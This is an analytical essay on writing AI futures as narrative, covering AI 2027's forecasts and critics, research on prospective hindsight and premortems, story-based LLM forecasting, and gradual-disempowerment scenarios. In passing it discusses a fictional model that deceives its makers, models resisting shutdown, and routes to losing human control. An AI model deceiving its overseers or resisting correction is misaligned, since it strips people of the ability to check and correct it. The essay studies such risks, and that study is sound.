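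Many readers assumed that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027. In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. According to Lifland, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but it had moved later by publication. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes.

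Their forecasts then moved in both directions. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In July, his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

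The biggest change came on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported that all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed things down. In August Kokotajlo, the member of the team who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. (They define it as the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.)

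Their main evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the company's progress was now about twice as fast as before and guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. If so, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions are. It adds that the public version of the study omits the detailed evidence for METR's view that faster growth in computing power cannot explain the change. The acceleration is well supported, but the five-month figure depends on METR's guess about how much of it came from AI.

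The rival-companies scenario's author expects much the same dynamics even if the dates are wrong and the events come in 2030 or 2035, because the story depends more on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from AI that automates research to superintelligence, than on when it begins. That seems right for the order of events and for the dilemma of having to act on suspicious but inconclusive evidence while a rival catches up.

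It is less clear that the vote would still be decisive under different assumptions. In *AI 2027* the takeoff lasts about a year, so a committee that makes the wrong choice in October has only weeks to correct it. If the takeoff lasted five years, the committee could vote every few months and reverse itself, so each vote would matter less. The committee is also under pressure because DeepCent is two months behind. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) judged in August that the story was wrong about China's mobilisation in mid-2026, and reported an estimate that Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones. With that lead, America would lose less by pausing, and the argument for continuing would be weaker.

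The scenario's politics also depend on its dates. In the slowdown ending, the sitting Vice President wins the November 2028 presidential election, largely because of the treaty. If the committee voted in 2030 instead, a different administration would be in office and the committee would have different members.

Since August 2026 the *AI 2027* team has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, and it no longer tries to allow for government intervention. These forecasts give the date when superhuman AI would arrive if nobody chose to slow down, so they leave out the choice that decides the outcome in *AI 2027*.

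### The critics and the authors' defence

Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, approved of the scenario's aim of rousing people but argued that narrative technique, rather than forecasting, is "carrying the weight". One of his examples is the step from Agent-2 to Agent-3. The story moves to the White House instead of explaining how engineers would build Agent-3, and readers learn of the new model through a briefing in which the President and his advisers have seen an early version.

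Lifland's account partly supports Marcus. The forecasts of computing power came early and shaped the story, while those of dates and takeoff speed came later and mainly explained the authors' reasoning. But events have gone against Marcus on the point he pressed hardest. He thought it unlikely that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025, and he expected the scenario to be wrong by years if not decades. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75 percent. At 75 percent, a three-year scenario would take four years.

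Marcus also multiplied probabilities. He imagined eight conditions that the race ending needs, gave each a 5 percent chance, treated them as independent and got about four in a hundred billion. With a 70 percent chance for each, the same calculation gives about 6 percent, so the result depends almost entirely on the probability chosen for each condition. His argument counts against expecting the race ending to come true in detail, but not against the claim that a vote like the committee's would change the odds.

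A more damaging criticism comes from a reader who largely agrees with *AI 2027*. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, by a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, calls the course of events "unrealistically smooth". The comment does not represent the institute's position. Choosing the most plausible next step each time leaves out wars, terrorist attacks, criminal chief executives and sudden legal changes, because each is unlikely in any given month, and the same habit makes people underestimate how long it takes to renovate a house.

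Lifland accepts this and thinks *AI 2027* should probably have included more upheavals. His example is a drastic event with a 3 percent chance each month, which a month-by-month scenario will always omit. The vote comes 30 months after the publication of *AI 2027*, so the chance that the event occurs at least once in that time is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 percent. With five independent events of that kind, the chance that at least one occurs is about 99 percent. Adding one of them makes the story more realistic in general but, as both Lifland and the MIRI writer note, easier to attack for that particular invention.

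The committee's vote stands out in AI 2027 partly because the scenario has no war over Taiwan, financial crash or assassination, which leaves few other events that could be the turning point. A real 2027 would probably contain several such shocks, and any of them could change what the committee knew, who sat on it or whether it ever met.

Some readers prefer to treat the scenario as science fiction, in which an author grants a premise and works out strictly what follows. On this reading, the vote is decisive because the story assumes that people can align a superintelligence, but only if they slow down a little. If alignment were either impossible or easy, the vote would not determine whether disaster follows. The vote's dependence on this premise does not make the premise false, but it is a reason to look outside the story for evidence about how hard alignment is.

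*AI 2027*'s general reply to critics is a defense of its method. Its website gives predictive accuracy as the goal and explains that the scenario is concrete because claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. The project also invited people to write competing scenarios and offered prizes for the best. Kokotajlo had reason to trust the approach. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recalls his 2021 forecast of the years up to 2026 and remarks that somebody who missed the date could have taken it for a somewhat garbled history.

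Concrete predictions do expose errors. Because *AI 2027* gave figures for each period, its authors could measure how far reality lagged behind the scenario and adjust their forecasts. They could also see that the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was close to accurate and that the next one, on China, was not. With vaguer predictions, they could have claimed success on both.

This defence works better for the dated entries than for the branch. By the end of 2027 anybody will be able to check whether a company has caught its best model deceiving it and whether a committee has voted on what to do, but nobody will see what the opposite vote would have led to. Researchers can test the conditions behind the choice sooner, by checking how far the nearest rival lags behind, whether models resist being shut down, and how long it takes to replace a misaligned model with a better one.

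## Does telling the future as if it were past improve judgement or distort it?

*AI 2027* mostly reports events as they happen. Other scenarios have a narrator who looks back from a later date, so readers get an invented ending and an explanation of how it came about. Psychologists call imagining that a future event has already happened, and then explaining it, "prospective hindsight". The students in Fischhoff's experiments did something similar, but they thought the endings they read were real.

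People recommend telling the future as if it were past because it helps them think of reasons for an imagined event, but worry that it also makes the event seem more likely. Experiments support both claims.

### Thirty percent more reasons

The best-known evidence comes from "Back to the Future", a 1989 article by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, they found that people gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might.

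Managers mostly know this result from *Performing a Project Premortem*, a Harvard Business Review article by the psychologist Klein (2007). Klein wrote that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" for future outcomes by 30 percent. Collins points out that the researchers counted the reasons and did not assess how good they were. A longer list may still miss the reason that matters.

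The past tense may not be what helps either. Suppose one group hears that a new employee may resign within six months, and another hears that six months have passed and she has resigned. The second group is looking back from a later date and is also certain of the outcome. To tell which difference matters, a researcher would need a third group that hears she will certainly resign. Collins attributes the 30 percent to certainty, so it isn't evidence that the past tense helps by itself.

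Tense may still affect which causes people think of. In the 1992 article *Temporal Perspective and Attributions*, participants imagined themselves or someone else succeeding or failing in the past, present or future. The article attributes conflicting earlier findings to a shift over time in how stable people think the causes are. This concerns the kind of cause people name, not whether they name the right one.

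### Imagining Carter, imagining Ford

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 undergraduates imagine the result of the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. In a second experiment, students who imagined a good season for their university's football team thought the team was more likely to reach a major end-of-season game than students who imagined a bad season did.

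Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because it creates causal connections in people's minds. Carroll's simpler proposal was that picturing an event makes it come to mind more easily, and people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind (the availability heuristic).

Explaining an event can make it seem likelier, even to people who know it was invented. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide or a campaign for political office. They then learned that nobody knew what had happened to the patient, but they still gave the event a higher likelihood than people who had not explained it. The same happened when participants knew from the start that the event was hypothetical. A disclaimer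 at the top of a scenario may therefore not prevent this effect.

Someone who imagines a Carter victory might notice real strengths in Carter's campaign and reasonably raise their estimate of his chances. But that cannot justify the whole effect, because the people who imagined Ford winning shifted their estimates toward Ford on the same public evidence. The shifts depended mostly on which winner the researcher had asked people to picture.

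A convincing explanation of how an event could happen should count for little in judging its probability, because people can explain almost anything. Bayes's rule, the correct way to revise a probability on new evidence, shows how little. It multiplies the odds of an event by the chance of finding the evidence if the event is coming, divided by the chance of finding it if it is not. Here the evidence is that somebody thought of a convincing explanation. Suppose people can do that 99 percent of the time for events that will happen and 95 percent of the time for events that won't. The ratio is about 1.04, so a probability of 10 percent rises to 10.4 percent. The explanation remains weak evidence until somebody checks the facts it relies on.

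Imagining an event can also change what people do. In a study by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982), some householders in Arizona heard about the advantages of cable television and others imagined themselves enjoying it. About 20 percent of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47 percent of the second.

The effect of imagining an event depends on how easy it is to picture. Psychologists told students about an invented disease and had some of them imagine catching it. Those students thought they were more likely to get the disease when its symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle pains, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors gave more weight to a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who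 would also match.

Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, found the same pattern when students listed reasons of their own. Before a real exam, or just after learning their grades, students listed either three or twelve thoughts about succeeding or failing. Listing three ways to succeed affected their judgements in much the same way as listing twelve ways to fail. Three reasons come easily, but a student who struggles to find a twelfth way to fail may conclude that failure is not very likely. A longer list of reasons can therefore make the outcome seem less probable, which weakens the case for reading the 30 percent gain as an improvement in forecasting.

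### Why a longer story can seem more likely

A scenario usually adds detail, and detail can only lower the probability of the whole. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and the second factor cannot exceed 1, so A and B together are never more probable than A alone.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether experts respect this rule, and reported the results in a 1983 article. In July 1982 they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for the invasion with the suspension. (These are geometric means, which a few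 very high answers affect less than they would an ordinary average.)

Analysts gave the story with both an invasion and a break in relations between the two governments more than three times the probability of the story with only the break, though every future that contains the first story also contains the second. Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The invasion raised the estimate because it gave the governments a reason to break off relations, which would otherwise be a strange thing for them to do.

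The result does not show which estimate was wrong. The analysts who saw only the suspension may have set it too low because they had not thought of Poland. In that case the story was useful, and the right response would have been to raise the estimate for a suspension from any cause. The mistake is to think the particular story more likely than the general outcome.

Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make this mistake less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, about two-thirds of people gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 belonged to each group, only a quarter did. Counting helps people see that the second group is part of the first. A reader can do the same with a scenario by picturing 100 possible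 futures, counting those that reach the scenario's ending, and then counting how many of these follow its route.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team about to start a project imagines that the project has failed badly. In Klein's version, the team hears the plan, and the leader announces that it has failed. Members work alone to write down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading one reason each until the list is complete, and the manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's cases, a man who had said little until then pointed out that the software the team was writing for military planners would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve this but had been reluctant to mention it.

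The story of the laptop suggests that part of the benefit is social. The man probably already knew that the software was slow, but once the leader had said that the project failed, explaining why was no longer disloyal.

The best evidence on the quality of the reasons comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Bischoff and a colleague, which Collins describes in detail. Teams of four to six people, drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to give a torpedo a fuse that detonates near its target instead of on contact. Some teams used a premortem and the others ordinary brainstorming. Senior academics, who did not know which method a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility and counted it as good only if it scored above 70 on both. The premortem teams found significantly more good risks and suggested better changes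 to the plan. They were also better at finding surprises from the real project on which the researchers had based the plan, which is about as close as such an experiment can come to testing whether the reasons were correct. However, there were only 17 to 25 teams, and all of them worked on the same case.

Findings from workplaces and classrooms are mostly consistent with this. In *Premortem light*, teams used a short premortem for half of a set of challenges and their usual method for the other half. With the premortem they made better plans and fewer errors, and took no longer overall. EFCOG, an association of companies that run sites for the American Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and was enthusiastic about the risks they had identified. Because this was a review by practitioners and not an experiment, it is weaker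 evidence that another method would have missed those risks. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015), in *A User’s Guide to Debiasing*, suggest that somebody buying a house in 2015 should ask, "Here in 2035, why is my house worth less than what I paid?" They expect the question to dampen optimism, but say it needs further study.

Several experiments have found that imagining a plan's failure does reduce confidence in it. Collins reports a 2010 study, co-written by Klein, in which 178 students assessed a university's plan for a flu lockdown. Imagining that the plan had failed cut their confidence about twice as much as listing its advantages and disadvantages did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a plan for dealing with a security breach on a university network. One group imagined that the plan had failed completely, another imagined that it had succeeded completely,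 and a third did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most in the group that imagined failure.

The premortem makes use of Carroll's effect. Picturing failure makes it seem likelier, which corrects a team's estimate only if the team was too hopeful. Suppose a premortem lowers confidence by 15 points and the plan's real chance of success is 60 percent. A team that started at 80 percent ends at 65, closer to the real chance, but a team that started at 60 ends at 45, further from it. Neither the flu plan nor the network plan had a real outcome to compare with the students' confidence. Most teams are probably too hopeful, so the technique is worth having, but a team can't tell from the size of the drop how overconfident it was.

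In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) report three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in all. The participants predicted basketball play-offs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. People who imagined doing badly became less confident, especially compared with people who imagined doing well. They also blamed a larger share of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results. These people were judging their own performance, and a team that reads its reasons aloud may be harder on itself. Still, a team could check how many of the reasons on its list it can do something about.

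### Language models that narrate the future

Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, tried a similar device on ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. The models' training data nominally stopped in September 2021, so the economists asked about events of 2022. They either asked directly or asked for a story set later, such as one in which a family watches the Academy Awards on television and hears the winner's name, or the chairman of the Federal Reserve looks back on the year's inflation. Across 100 prompts, GPT-4 was significantly more accurate when it told stories than when it was asked directly.

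The result has at least three possible explanations. The story form may have drawn out a better forecast. It may have got round GPT-4's tendency to refuse to make predictions, so that the comparison was between a guess and no answer. Or GPT-4 may have been recalling some of the answers from its training data. According to OpenAI's technical report, that data included a small amount of material from after September 2021, and the 2022 Academy Awards got a great deal of coverage.

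Later work makes the third explanation, leaked data, hard to dismiss. In 2025 Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu showed that a newer model, GPT-4o, could recall many past economic figures almost exactly, even when told to ignore everything after a certain date. A test on events that a model might have read about therefore cannot separate forecasting from memory. Janna Lu avoided this problem in 2025 by giving models 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers became known only after the models' training had ended. The models were less accurate when they wrote a fictional scene set after the event than when they answered directly. This result is consistent with leakage but does not prove that leakage caused the earlier gain, since Lu used different models and questions.

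There is also reason to expect stories to predict worse. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubted that a model would predict the future without further training, because every text about the future in its training data was written by someone who didn't know what would happen. A model asked for a newspaper from 2030 may well produce what people today write when they invent one. The paper's remark that GPT-3.5 seemed to treat such texts as fiction was anecdotal, and models have changed a great deal since, but the point about training data still applies. Novelists choose endings to interest readers, so a model that imitates them will produce too many interesting endings.

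### A memo from June 2028

On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, subtitled "A Thought Exercise in Financial History, from the Future". Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". The rest is written as a memo to investors from June 2028, explaining a crisis already under way. In the memo's 2028, AI agents have replaced a large part of the white-collar workforce, and people without salaries have stopped spending. The S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen 38 percent, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

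The Dow Jones index fell 821.9 points, or 1.7 percent, that Monday, and the S&P 500 fell 1 percent, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. By 4:29 that afternoon, less than half an hour after trading ended, DePorre's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* (2026) had named the memo as the primary reason for the selling. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that fiction might, for the first time, have been part of the reason for a fall in the market.

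The memo spread among traders over the weekend, and prices fell on the Monday. People named the memo as the cause that same afternoon, when they already knew prices had fallen. City AM mentions two other pressures, uncertainty about trade and a new AI tool that Anthropic had released earlier in the month. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026) remarked that the memo was "suddenly cited as the catalyst" and asked whether the fall was really about AI. In most years the S&P 500 falls by 1 percent or more on at least a dozen days, and commentators find a reason for nearly all of them.

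Whether the memo made a difference depends on what prices would have done that Monday without it, which nobody can observe. Comparing the companies that the memo describes as losers with similar companies that it leaves out would give a partial answer. If the first group fell much further, the memo probably moved at least those shares. Even then, a trader may have sold without believing the memo, because she expected other people to sell.

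In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, and repeats the familiar account that thousands of Americans panicked. In 2013 the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued that few people had heard the broadcast and that newspapers had greatly exaggerated the panic. If they are right, the comparison fits better than Krugman intended, because the fiction's effect may have been overstated in both cases.

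The memo's stated aim was to examine a neglected possibility and leave readers better prepared for it. The experiments on premortems suggest that a look back from 2028 is a reasonable way to do that. An investor can examine each causal link in the memo separately, asking how fast companies could replace their staff or how much consumer spending depends on the people they would dismiss. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, took this approach, arguing that the memo got the economics wrong. But an investor who sold shares on Monday because the memo was gripping was using it to judge how likely a crisis was, which nothing in the research from Carroll onwards supports.

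An investor who wants a probability needs to estimate it separately, from how often unemployment has risen that fast before and from what is different now. Explaining a different outcome also helps. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who had explained one result became less biased towards it once they had explained another plausible one. A reader of the memo could write a second one, also dated June 2028, that explains just as confidently why AI had raised wages, and then see how convincing the first still seems.

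## Can a scenario be written without borrowing hindsight?

Two memos dated June 2028, one explaining a crisis and the other a boom, make it harder to treat either as the only way things could go. Novelists have long done something like this inside a single story. Gary Saul Morson, an American scholar of Russian literature, named the technique sideshadowing in *Narrative and Freedom* (1994). An author who sideshadows shows both what happens at a given moment and what else could have happened.

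When Juliet first sees Romeo, she says that if he is married her grave will probably be her wedding bed, and anyone who knows the play recognizes that this foreshadows her death. As Gibson explains in *In the Sideshadows* (2021), Morson admired such effects but objected that they shrink the present, because a character with a settled fate has nothing real left to decide. Gibson's example of sideshadowing is Francis Spufford's novel *Light Perpetual*, which follows the lives that five children might have had if a German rocket had not killed them in London in 1944.

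Gibson also finds sideshadowing in public health. In the summer of 2021, modellers at the University of Washington expected American coronavirus cases to level off at about 300,000 a day. They said the number could be about a tenth of that if everybody wore a mask, though one of them admitted this was unlikely. Gibson thinks they published the second figure partly to change people's behaviour. Their forecast contained a difference-making claim about masks.

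### Judging people who could not know

In *Foregone Conclusions*, a book about how writers have narrated the Holocaust, Bernstein (1994) coined the word "backshadowing" for storytelling in which the narrator and listener, who both know the outcome, judge the people in the story "as though they should have known what was to come" (quoted in Swanson's 1995 review). Bernstein's first example is a biography of Franz Kafka that mentions the birth of Kafka's sister and then the birth, earlier the same year, of Adolf Hitler in a town not far away. Both facts are true, but nobody in the Kafka family could have connected them.

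Bernstein's most controversial example is Aharon Appelfeld's novel *Badenheim 1939*, in which Jewish holidaymakers stay cheerful while officials turn their Austrian spa town into a transit camp. Michael Ignatieff, reviewing the book for The New Republic, notes that by 1939 any German Jew who could was already begging for visas, so the date in the English title makes the characters look more foolish than real people were. Bernstein wanted to defend "the reasonableness of those who made the fatally wrong guesses". Many French Jews, for instance, remembered the Dreyfus affair, the persecution of a Jewish army officer in the 1890s, and concluded that their community had already survived the worst.

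Readers of *AI 2027*, much like readers of *Badenheim 1939*, know more than the characters do. They know that Agent-4 is working against its makers, while the committee has only test results that might have an innocent explanation. After reading that humanity goes extinct, they will find it hard to believe that six sensible people could have voted to continue. Unlike historians, scenario writers invent the outcome, so they can make any hesitation look foolish by deciding what follows it.

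Scenarios could also encourage backshadowing of real people. If an AI system causes a disaster in 2029, critics will probably find a scenario that described something similar and ask why officials ignored it. They will have less reason to mention the many scenarios that described something else. Officials may still deserve blame, but to establish that, critics would need to show what evidence officials had before the disaster and how it compared with the evidence for other dangers.

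### Stories with more than one way on

In *Future Narratives*, Bode and Dietrich (2013) classify stories by structure instead of subject. They call a situation that allows more than one continuation a node. A story with at least one node is a Future Narrative, and a story made only of events is a Past Narrative. A story set in the future can therefore be a Past Narrative, as most utopian novels are. By this test, Citrini's memo from 2028 is a Past Narrative, while *AI 2027* is a Future Narrative with one node.

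One of their examples is a German children's book in which the reader, pursued through Aztec Mexico, chooses what to do next. It has 66 sections, 52 of which end in a choice between two pages. Sometimes the choice is blind, as when the reader flees a puma and has to enter a temple by the left or the right door. Elsewhere the reader knows something about the options, for example that the main road is quick but exposed and the jungle slow but hidden. Some routes rejoin on the same page.

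Nodes do not guarantee openness, however. Bode and Dietrich observe that the more reliably people know where each choice leads, the more the story shrinks to a few separate straight lines. This fits *AI 2027*, where each vote leads to one detailed ending. Morson makes a similar complaint about what-if histories, which allow alternatives at a single moment and then follow one course of events, as if nobody afterwards had any choices. He would prefer a writer to imagine several alternatives at one moment, follow the choice people actually made, and then do the same at the next moment.

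An author could not write out every continuation, because even one two-way choice a month would produce more than a billion endings in the thirty months from the publication of *AI 2027* to the committee's vote. Letting routes rejoin, as the children's book does, reduces the number by treating two futures as one when the difference between them does not affect the outcome in question. But the author has to decide which differences to ignore, so a branching story still involves the selection that White described.

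### A disaster without a decisive month

A scenario can also avoid an invented turning point by leaving out the decisive event. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a sudden jump in AI ability or AI systems conspiring to take power.

One AI scenario starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. About 60 percent of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Firms therefore have to pay people and produce what those people want to buy. If AI does most of the work, workers no longer receive most of the income, and firms have less reason to produce what people need. A firm that keeps humans in charge out of principle loses to competitors that don't.

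A similar change affects governments, because a state that lives on taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens and has less reason to give them a say. Companies can also spend their growing profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the trend. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but decide very little, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food and energy in an economy that no longer exists for them.

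No single month is decisive in this account, but it still has an ending, which the paper calls "effectively irreversible". If people could recover their influence in 2035 but not in 2050, they lost that ability in between, even if no particular day marks the loss. A later economist would also find ordinary turning points. One of the paper's graphs shows wages rising at first and then collapsing before machines can do every task. The peak is a turning point in Abbott's sense, and people living through it would see the highest wages in history.

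Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this account and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse. In both, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies or changed how others used them. The criticism is a little too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and explain why that would be difficult. But they describe in detail only futures in which resistance fails, and their case would be easier to judge if they also described one in which it succeeded.

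Jedlička expects the future to branch and sometimes reverse rather than follow a straight line, but he also proposes a "social singularity", an upheaval that people bring about because they expect advanced AI to arrive. This adds another possible turning point, earlier than the one most scenarios describe.

Some gradual accounts end with an event that looks decisive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Reporters would surely call that event the turning point, but preventing it might achieve little. Morson's reading of Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, as Gibson describes it, helps explain why. Several sons want their father dead, and each makes the murder likelier by letting the others see that he does. One of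 them strikes the blow, but if somebody had stopped him, the father might well have died another way. Similarly, the trigger in a gradual catastrophe could have a very small D (the difference an event makes to an outcome's probability), while the earlier conditions had a large one.

### Five futures, ten endings

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios instead of one, each with a list of assumptions and two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one developer dominates.

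Before it wrote the plots, CFG listed the causes as nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether at least twenty countries sign a binding safety agreement. Of the 512 possible sets of answers, the team discarded those it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

This order of work bears on a disagreement between Gilman and White. Gilman thinks White would say that historians first choose a kind of plot, which then determines which causes they find satisfying. Gilman suspects that they may equally well weigh the causes first and choose the plot later. CFG's method shows that scenario writers can at least try to weigh the causes first.

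CFG still let plot influence which futures it included. It dropped those in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse are more relevant to policy. That is a sensible choice for a planning exercise, but it means that the share of bad endings among the ten cannot be treated as a probability. CFG itself says that its scenarios are not predictions.

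In the scenario "Plateau", AI progress slows during 2026, and in 2027 the leading company gambles on one enormous training run. In one ending the run disappoints, investors pull out, and AI becomes a cheap and useful tool. In the other it succeeds, a competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards and attack businesses around the world. The story branches on the result of an experiment, whereas *AI 2027* branches on a vote. The second ending contradicts the scenario's first assumption, that AI hits a hard limit however much computing power companies use.

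The two endings illustrate Gilman's claim that the present is the past of several possible futures. During 2026, before the endings diverge, companies release models that anyone can download. A historian in the first future would describe these releases as the origin of cheap AI for everybody, while a historian in the second would describe them as the start of the habits and hopes that led governments to ignore the danger. Gilman criticises the modernisation theorists of the 1950s and 1960s for writing as if they already knew which future would follow. They assumed that poorer countries would follow the path of the West, so they looked in those countries mainly for early signs of it.

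Events in 2026 have already gone against "Plateau", in which progress levels off by the end of the year. METR's study of Anthropic points to acceleration instead. Because CFG published a set of scenarios, readers can give this one less weight and still use the others, which is an advantage over a single story. But each of the ten endings, read alone, still follows from one fork. Readers can also tell from titles such as "A bright winter" what kind of story to expect.

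### Rewriting the committee's vote

An author can rewrite the branch point of *AI 2027* to include only what people could know on the day. The rewritten entry begins with an event that outsiders can check: "On 15 October 2027 a newspaper publishes a memo in which safety researchers at a leading AI company ask it to stop using its best model." It leaves out the model's secret plans, because nobody in the committee room knows them.

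Next the author names an outcome and a deadline, for example that by the end of 2030 no human institution can correct or switch off the most capable AI system. The author then lists decisions still to come and forecasts the outcome for each way they could go. The figures below are invented to show the method and assume that each decision is equally likely to go either way.

| Decision still to come | Chance of losing control if it goes the first way | Chance if it goes the second way | Difference |
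|---|---|---|---|
| The committee keeps using the model, or stops | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| America and China reject a joint pause, or agree to one | 48% | 32% | 16 points |
| The company keeps outside researchers away from the model, or lets them question it | 47% | 33% | 14 points |

Each pair of forecasts averages 40 percent. The averages have to agree because each is the chance of the same outcome as seen from the same day. Readers can use this to catch mistakes. If the author thought the committee had a 90 percent chance of continuing, the first pair would average 48 percent, and the other two pairs would have to change to match.

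The author also has to separate the effect of a decision from the effect of the kind of people who make it. A committee cautious enough to stop using the model would probably also welcome a treaty, and some of the 20 points might then be due to the treaty. The figures should estimate what would happen if somebody settled this one decision and left the rest of the situation alone.

*AI 2027* presents only the first of these decisions as a choice between two futures, and readers naturally take it for the turning point. With these figures, the treaty matters four-fifths as much as the vote, and access for outside researchers matters seven-tenths as much. If the effects simply add up, the chance of losing control is 65 percent when all three decisions go badly and 15 percent when all go well. The vote accounts for 20 of the 50 points between them. An official who has no influence over the committee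 but can get outside researchers into the company could learn from the table, but not from the story, that this is well worth doing.

The author can rewrite the narrator's later remarks in the same way. "The problem was real and the fixes didn't work" becomes a report that the tests no longer find the warning signs and researchers disagree about why. The remark that December was probably the last month in which humans had a chance becomes a forecast: "On 31 December the chance of losing control stands at 65 percent, up from 40 in October, and we expect no later decision to change it by more than five points." Somebody could make that claim in December, without having seen the following years, and turn out to be wrong.

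The author has still chosen the outcome, the deadline and three decisions out of hundreds, and a different outcome could put those decisions in a different order. But a reader who thinks the author has missed a decision can add a row to the table, which is much easier than adding a decision to a finished story, where everything after it would have to change.

### Would anybody read it?

One obvious objection is that such a text is dull and will persuade nobody. Ignatieff, summarising Bernstein, writes that "we prefer stories to no story", even frightening ones. Bode and Dietrich make the point with climate science. During the Bali climate conference of December 2007, the *Guardian* described the world after one, two, three or four degrees of warming. Hundreds of scientists had produced the underlying data with some of the most powerful computers available, but Bode and Dietrich argue that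 the results could affect policy only after somebody had turned them into narratives. If that is right, an author who wants governments to prepare for AI must publish more than a table.

A good reply is to publish the story and the forecast together and mark which claims belong to which. Raven and Elahi (2015), in *The New Narrative*, separate the content of a study of the future (its data and analysis) from the form in which an audience receives it. The same content can become a short story, a film or a set of graphs. They add that skilful storytelling cannot make up for bad data. An author can therefore write the committee's vote as a tense scene and print the table beside it, with a note that the scene is one of many ways the month could go.

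The *Guardian* did something like this when it printed a shorter version of its four climates in 2009. It said that three degrees of warming looked increasingly likely and that limiting warming to one degree was virtually impossible, so a reader frightened by a description could still learn how seriously to take it. Numerical probabilities would have been better than these loose labels.

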